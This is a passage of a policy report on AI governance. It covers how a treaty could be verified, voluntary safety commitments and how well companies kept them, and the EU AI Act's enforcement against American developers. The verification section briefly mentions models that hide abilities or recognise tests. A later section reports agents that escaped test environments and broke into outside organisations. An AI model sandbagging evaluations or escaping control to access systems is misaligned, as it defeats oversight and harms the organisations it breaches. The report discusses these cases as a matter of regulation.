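A country can agree with all of this and still want a treaty, because it can use its lead to bargain. If McGuire is right that the gap is small, the United States may get better terms now than in a few years. McBride and Thierer also offered no comparable research on cyberattacks, and most of the serious problems since then have concerned cyberattacks. The Trump administration reportedly acted against Anthropic in June 2026 because it feared hacking.

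McBride and Thierer write that if the United States accepts controls, other countries will use the time to catch up or even race ahead. That is true of one-sided controls, which the Senate would probably reject anyway. Mutual limits would slow China too, and a duty to report incidents would hardly slow anyone. But the argument still applies to a mutual cap on capabilities, because the country behind can keep advancing until it reaches the limit while the leader has to wait there. The lead shrinks even if nobody cheats, so supporters of a cap have to argue that avoiding a catastrophe matters more than keeping the lead.

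McBride and Thierer also expect cheating. They argue that countries break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. This suggests that authoritarian governments comply better when other countries can inspect them.

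In 2008, according to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a weapon that the missile treaty prohibited. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. The delay was tolerable because missiles take years to build in numbers that matter. But a developer that broke an AI agreement for even one year could gain a decisive advantage, so an AI treaty would need to catch violations within weeks or months.

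Their last premise is that nobody could check compliance. People disagree about what a "safe" or "fair" model is even within one country, so governments have no common standard to enforce. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would be unlikely to grant. Training also gets cheaper every year, so inspectors would have to monitor more developers over time.

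The point about definitions is sound, but it applies only to a treaty that requires AI to be "aligned" with shared values. Negotiators could instead choose duties that outsiders can observe, such as registering data centres or reporting a break-in within 72 hours. The point about access has weakened inside the United States, where the leading developers now let some outsiders test their models, but it remains strong between rivals. Falling costs make any fixed limit on computing power less effective over time. The limit could be lowered later, but that would make the treaty much more intrusive.

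The case against a treaty that caps AI capabilities without verification is persuasive. But it gives the United States little reason to refuse an agreement on incident reports, because a country that cheated would gain less than it would under a cap, and countries that complied would lose almost nothing.

### What verification would need

To verify compliance with a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to know where advanced chips are, what their owners use them for and what the resulting models can do.

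Finding the chips is the easiest part. A frontier training run needs at least tens of thousands of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Each government could declare its large data centres, and others could compare the list with satellite images, power use and sales records. Sales records are useful because only a few companies can make the best chips, but they will become less useful as China makes its own. Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent said they were ordering few because China wanted to build up its own industry. Export controls encourage that choice, so although they slow China now, they could make its chips harder to count later.

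Knowing what the chips are doing is harder, because a building that trains a model looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors would later sample some chips and ask the developer for a record of the training run that produced those weights. They could recompute parts of the run to check the record. A developer hiding a large run would have to keep every chip involved out of the sample, which is hard if inspectors know how many chips exist. The method needs secure chips and tamper-proof logs, and inspectors would have to handle some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

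A developer could undermine tests of finished models by showing inspectors one model and releasing another. Inspectors can detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. They would have more trouble detecting a model that performed below its ability in tests, either because its developer had trained it to hide an ability or because it could recognise a test.

The most detailed draft treaty combines nearly all of these methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold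 for the ban is one hundredth of the threshold in California's safety law. Owners of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor.

Better training methods let a developer get the same ability from fewer calculations, so the draft agreement would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to use interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence services to find out what researchers were working on. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement. In the United States, the ban on research would also face First Amendment challenges, especially if it stopped scientists from publishing ideas.

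### Which duties are easy to check

A less ambitious agreement could leave out most of this machinery. How much it needed would depend on the duty:

| Duty | How another country could check it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | See whether the documents arrive and whether the tests work | Easy |
| Make developers publish safety plans | Read the plans | Easy, though a plan can be false |
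| Declare large data centres | Satellite images, power use, chip sales, site visits | Fairly easy for large sites; harder if chips are spread out |
| Test models before release | Review results; compare the tested and released versions | Moderate, with access to the model |
| Report incidents | Compare reports with what victims and security firms find | Moderate for attacks on outsiders; hard for failures inside a laboratory |
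| Keep training runs below a set size | Chip counts, secure logs, inspections | Hard |
| Protect model weights from theft | Security audits on site | Hard, because audits expose the defences |
| Stop research on AI that improves itself | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Very hard |
| Keep people in charge of military decisions | Almost none; a software change can remove the human step | Close to impossible |

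Governments could easily carry out Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices without placing any new duty on developers. Casar's proposed ban on self-improving AI would be very hard to enforce internationally, although American regulators could enforce it at home with subpoenas and inspections. The Shenzhen understanding would be almost impossible to verify even if the two governments wrote it down.

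Incident reporting is the most promising of the duties that would affect companies, because incidents that harm outsiders often come to light anyway. A government that stayed silent about a break-in would risk having the victim reveal it. Each country could also check whether the other had passed a domestic law of the kind Triolo described. Chinese officials could read an American reporting statute and follow the court cases against companies that broke it. American officials would learn less from a Chinese statute, because China's regulators publish less about enforcement and its journalists cannot freely investigate whether companies comply.

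## Which non-binding commitments are realistic, and whether they are kept

American officials and companies have made many promises on AI safety that no court can enforce, and a summit could realistically produce more. Companies usually keep the promises that are cheap and visible, such as publishing a safety plan or joining a forum, but they have a much worse record on expensive work that outsiders cannot see, such as protecting model weights from theft.

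### Six kinds of promise

The table lists each kind of promise, with an example and an estimate of how likely the US government or American companies are to accept another of that kind at a summit.

| Kind of promise | Example that Americans have accepted | Prospects at a summit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | The New Delhi declaration | Very good, if the text stays voluntary and creates no new international body |
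| Company safety frameworks | The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Good; companies make the promise and governments only welcome it |
| Testing and audits | The June 2026 framework on early access; the White House Accord | Good if American officials or private auditors do the testing, poor if a foreign body does |
| Incident alerts | The US-China channel; the Paris Call | Fair between governments; some companies have already agreed |
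| Joint technical work | The network of government AI institutes | Good, because the work is scientific and each government runs its own institute |
| Common reporting forms | The G7's Hiroshima framework | Good for companies that already publish similar information |

Whether a non-binding commitment is realistic depends mostly on who would be in charge of it, and testing is the clearest example. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his order on frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he would do nothing to get in the way of the American lead (Fortune, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains that the version he signed in June left early access voluntary. Trump hesitated over the role of his own officials, so he is unlikely to let an international body test American models.

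### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signers, and four more had joined by February 2025. The 20 companies include nearly all the large American developers and three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the best-known Chinese models, did not sign.

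Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. The strongest clause, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), is a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can make this promise easy to keep by setting them high.

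The commitments set one firm deadline, which was for companies to publish their safety frameworks, containing the thresholds and procedures, by the Paris summit in February 2025. No official body checks whether they did, and a company that breaks a commitment faces only criticism.

### The Hiroshima forms and the institute network

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have not signed the code in the way they signed some national commitments.

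Since February 2025 they have been able to report on it instead, by filling in a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The questions include how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-made content. The OECD published the first 20 organisations' answers that April, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Organisations are supposed to update their answers yearly, but the OECD does not audit the answers and has no penalty for organisations that stop. The main benefit is that readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions.

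The institute network also began in Seoul, according to Freshfields. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China is not a member. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the network's current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, six months after the Trump administration dropped it from the American institute's name.

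The network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests to check whether laboratories in different countries get the same results from the same model. Nobody can breach this arrangement, because it sets no deadlines and places no duties on companies. But a workable duty to test models would require an agreed method, and governments are most likely to develop that method through the network.

### The White House Accord

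On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed, and that Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The signatories did not include Microsoft or Amazon, which train their own models and run much of the world's cloud computing.

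Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
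3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

White House officials and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker promise about the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January.

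The Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company therefore hires the auditor that will judge it. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow common standards and answer to a regulator. The six companies promised to meet regularly to set their own standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

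Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When reporters asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts when a company deceives its customers.

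### The Paris Call

Six weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), taken from the Canadian prime minister's office, has three groups of signers:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
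- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, so their governments knew about the declaration they did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not. Others can still join.

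The developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have ways of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, to put non-sensitive results in a public repository in a standard format, and to strengthen early warning of serious incidents.

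In much of the text, the signers promise only to design something later. For example, they agreed only to study an international mechanism for cooperation. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* found no penalties or compulsory deadlines in the text, and no international authority that could order a developer to stop a model.

| | Signers or members | Notable absences | Deadlines | Who checks | After a breach |
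|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Frameworks by February 2025 | No official body | Criticism |
| Hiroshima framework | 20 organisations in the first round | Meta, xAI | Yearly updates | The OECD publishes answers without auditing them | Nothing |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | China | None | The members | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | Six companies and Trump | Microsoft, Amazon | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors the companies hire | No penalty announced |
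| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies, four civil society groups | United States, China, Google, Meta | None | No body named | Nothing |

### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

The best evidence on compliance comes from the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

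Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence on each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%.

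The averages for individual promises are more useful to someone drafting a new promise. All 16 companies passed the question about joining a forum for sharing safety information because they had all joined a consortium run by the American AI safety institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government. Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made images and audio, is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

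The researchers counted only what companies had published, so a company with a low score may have acted without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail, but at least one had published enough to pass each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably have said more.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under Trump. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

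### How companies carried out the Seoul commitments

By November 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signers had published a safety framework. All three Chinese signers were among the eight that had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

The deadline seems to have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in early February, just before the Paris summit or as it opened, though xAI's was only a draft. xAI promised a final version within three months and took six. Governments did worse with their own Seoul plan for risk thresholds, since the Paris statement built on none of the earlier commitments, as Transformer's *Leaked* noted.

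AI companies have published safety frameworks but promised little that is definite in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

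Nuclear power is a demanding standard for an industry as young as AI. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. Even so, a company that copied the best practice among its rivals on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new practices.

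The White House Accord deals with one of the weakest areas in those frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and the typical company had no senior executive in charge of risk. Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees would fill some of those gaps. These are among the easier gaps to fill, because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to organise such oversight. But the Accord lets each company decide how much risk is too much, which is a harder question.

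### When companies rewrite their promises

A company can also change its promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic later presented this policy as its version of the plans companies had promised in Seoul. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on risk, which are easier for outsiders to check but do not halt development.

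The Seoul clause on not developing or deploying a dangerous model makes no exception for competitors' actions, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with it. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks that had become weaker without a clear explanation. They noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies list and justify their changes.

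Outsiders have little recourse when they think a company has broken a voluntary commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and the dispute ended there.

These cases support Amodei's argument that no company can hold back alone for long. They also suggest that a summit should try to get the same promise from all the leading developers at once. The White House Accord is stronger than the Paris Call in this respect, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed it.

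### How a promise can become enforceable

The most direct way to make a voluntary commitment binding is a statute. California's SB 53, which took effect 19 months after the Seoul summit, requires large developers to have safety frameworks like those promised there. The EU's code of practice also builds on such frameworks. Crowell & Moring finds many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, and the signers wrote that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law. Legislators can copy a promise more easily once several companies have shown that they can carry it out. But referring to a vague framework in a law doesn't make the framework more precise, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

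The government can also put a promise into its contracts. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A contractor that fails to comply can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model. The White House could require an external audit in the same way, without asking Congress. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that falsely claims to comply can owe three times the government's losses. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity.

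Consumer-protection law applies to what a company tells the public. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking the settlement. The commission could also treat a false claim about safety audits as deception if the claim mattered to customers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead President Trump's new task force on AI, so he is unlikely to bring such a case against the president's wishes. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and do not answer to Trump.

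Securities law becomes more important as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus already warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. Shareholders could sue a company that falsely told investors an independent auditor had checked its models. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. But judges usually excuse vague statements of good intentions, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

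A technical standard can gain legal force when a law refers to it or a judge uses it to decide whether a company was careless. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of a violation has a defence if it followed the federal government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The methods the institute network develops, or the standards the Accord's signers agree on, could be used in the same way.

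Insurers can make keeping a promise a condition of coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cybersecurity policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer covering AI developers could likewise ask about external audits, but this would work only if developers needed the insurance enough to answer.

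All these routes work better when the promise is specific. A judge can decide much more easily whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December than whether its controls were "robust".

### Do voluntary promises keep laws away?

Critics argue that voluntary promises make a law less likely because they let politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, says the White House commitments could become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

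Canada's experience gives the critics some support. Its government launched a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, to cover the period until Parliament passed an AI bill. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the code is still voluntary. But the bill had many other problems, so the code may not be why it failed.

Firmer evidence that promises without penalties can achieve little comes from the American chemical industry. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that then had no penalties, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined. A weak programme can attract companies that want the reputation of membership without spending what it takes to meet the programme's standards.

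Defenders of voluntary promises reply that the alternative is often no rule. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. Promises have also led to law before. Biden's executive order followed the first White House commitments by three months, and California built on the Seoul frameworks. Tech Monitor reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said regulation would "obviously have to" accompany them.

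The American evidence so far favors the defenders. State legislatures passed their strictest frontier AI laws after the voluntary commitments, and OpenAI and Anthropic now ask Congress for binding rules. The critics' warning matters more for promises that produce no public evidence. Legislators can use published audit findings to write a law or to show that they need one. But if only the board sees the findings, a company can still cite its audit as a reason for Congress to wait, and nobody outside can judge whether the audit was any good.

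### A checklist for new commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months later. The checklist below adds questions about dates, penalties and law. On each question, a commitment scores 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no.

| Question | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
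| Could an outsider tell whether a company had done what it promised? | 1: hiring an auditor is clear, "robust" controls are not | 1: publishing known risks is clear, but the common framework does not exist yet |
| Is there a date? | 2: December and January | 0 |
| Did the leading American developers sign? | 2: all five, though not Microsoft or Amazon | 1: OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Meta or xAI |
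| Does it ask for more than they already do or owe? | 1: many have safety teams, but few have outside audits | 1: a common repository is new, but much of the reporting is not |
| Will the public see the evidence? | 0: audit reports go to the board | 2: a public repository, except for sensitive results |
| Does someone independent check? | 1: yes, but each company picks its auditor | 1: outside experts test models, but nobody checks the signers |
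| Does a breach have consequences? | 0 | 0 |
| Is an American law close behind it? | 1: the FRONTIER Act has similar principles | 0: the United States did not sign |
| **Total out of 16** | **8** | **6** |

The totals are rough, because the questions are not equally important. A reader who cares most about transparency would put the Paris Call ahead.

The Accord's score could change soon. From 1 January 2027, journalists can ask all six companies who their auditor is, and a company that will not answer has probably missed the deadline. If the companies also agreed to publish the auditors' findings, the Accord would gain two points. The Paris Call could also gain two points if its signers set a date for opening the repository, and the Geneva summit in June would be convenient.

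## Binding rules that reach American companies without a US treaty

American developers already have binding safety duties abroad without a treaty, because a company that sells in a country has to follow that country's laws there. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

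Such rules would not count as international obligations under the four tests, because they create no obligations for the United States itself. They can still give a company much the same duties as a treaty would. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers foreign developers, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has far larger penalties and applies to a market of about 450 million people.

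### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to the definition reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. They therefore cover Meta's free models as well as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in October 2026 that it made no difference whether a provider was based in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026).

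All providers must document how their models work, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can extend the stricter duties to models trained with fewer calculations.

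The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and tampering.

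The Act doesn't require a licence or the Commission's approval before release. It is closer to the imagined agreement on incident reports than to the one on licensing, but it also imposes evaluation and security duties.

### The code of practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed code of practice, published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter sets deadlines for a first report on an incident: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

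Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the EU AI Act's requirements either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance another way.

Companies have good reasons to sign the EU code of practice. The Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance and must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The Trump administration saw this as coercion and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

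### Powers and fines

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

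Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be liable for up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer's turnover was €20 billion:

- 3% of €20 billion is €600 million.
- €600 million is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million.

For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The AI Act's 7% maximum, which some news reports cite, applies only to banned uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people harmfully.

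The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing it access to a model. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult because American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines. But the large developers have European offices and customers, and regulators can take a model off the European market even if its developer has neither.

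### The agents that left their test environments

Incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of these powers. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, an official said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

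In August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen later said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 companies questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

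The EU AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so neither company faces a formal accusation yet.

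### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over tests like these.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory would apply the Act to more of a company's internal work than the official's statement did.

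The text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. But the Act seems to mean trials that a company plans, and these were not planned. The Commission can also point out that developers must notify it about a powerful model while they are still building it, so at least one duty begins before release. And if a model that escaped was already on sale in Europe, its developer could not rely on an exemption for testing before release.

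The Commission has a stronger case where it can show harm inside the EU. It asked both companies whether the breaches had affected European organisations, and OpenAI's agents are known to have taken over a German website. If judges still accept the lawyers' reading, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous work that frontier developers do.

### Ways around the rules

A company can avoid the Act's duties for a model by keeping it out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation there, though its complaint was mainly about privacy law. The licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. A developer that withholds a commercial product loses revenue, but one that uses its best model only for internal research loses nothing in Europe. The Act therefore has more effect on commercial products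 than on a race to build self-improving AI.

Most developers sell in Europe and rarely train a separate model for it, so a safety evaluation done for Brussels can also protect people elsewhere. Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, reports that Virkkunen similarly said that international companies take EU rules into account and that Europe thereby helps to set standards.

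The EU can also drop or delay its rules. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, in the same week that Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU did not postpone enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

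Staffing is another limit. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

### Pressure from Washington

The administration does not accept that Europe is free to regulate its own market when American companies are affected, although Kratsios's argument in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" would seem to imply it. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in September 2026 that Washington would not allow others to regulate American companies so heavily that the United States could not outpace China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

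Most of the pressure so far has concerned other European laws, especially the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest online platforms treat competitors, and taxes on digital services. The methods would work just as well against the AI Act:

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules burden American companies |
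| June 2025 | After US pressure, Canada dropped a digital tax hours before it was due to start |
| December 2025 | The US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named several, including the AI developer Mistral |
| July 2026 | Trump promised an investigation and a "substantial" tariff after the EU fined Google €890 million |
| October 2026 | The administration again refused to lower steel tariffs unless the EU enforced the Digital Markets Act more gently |
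| November 2026 | The State Department opposed a proposed EU-wide digital levy |

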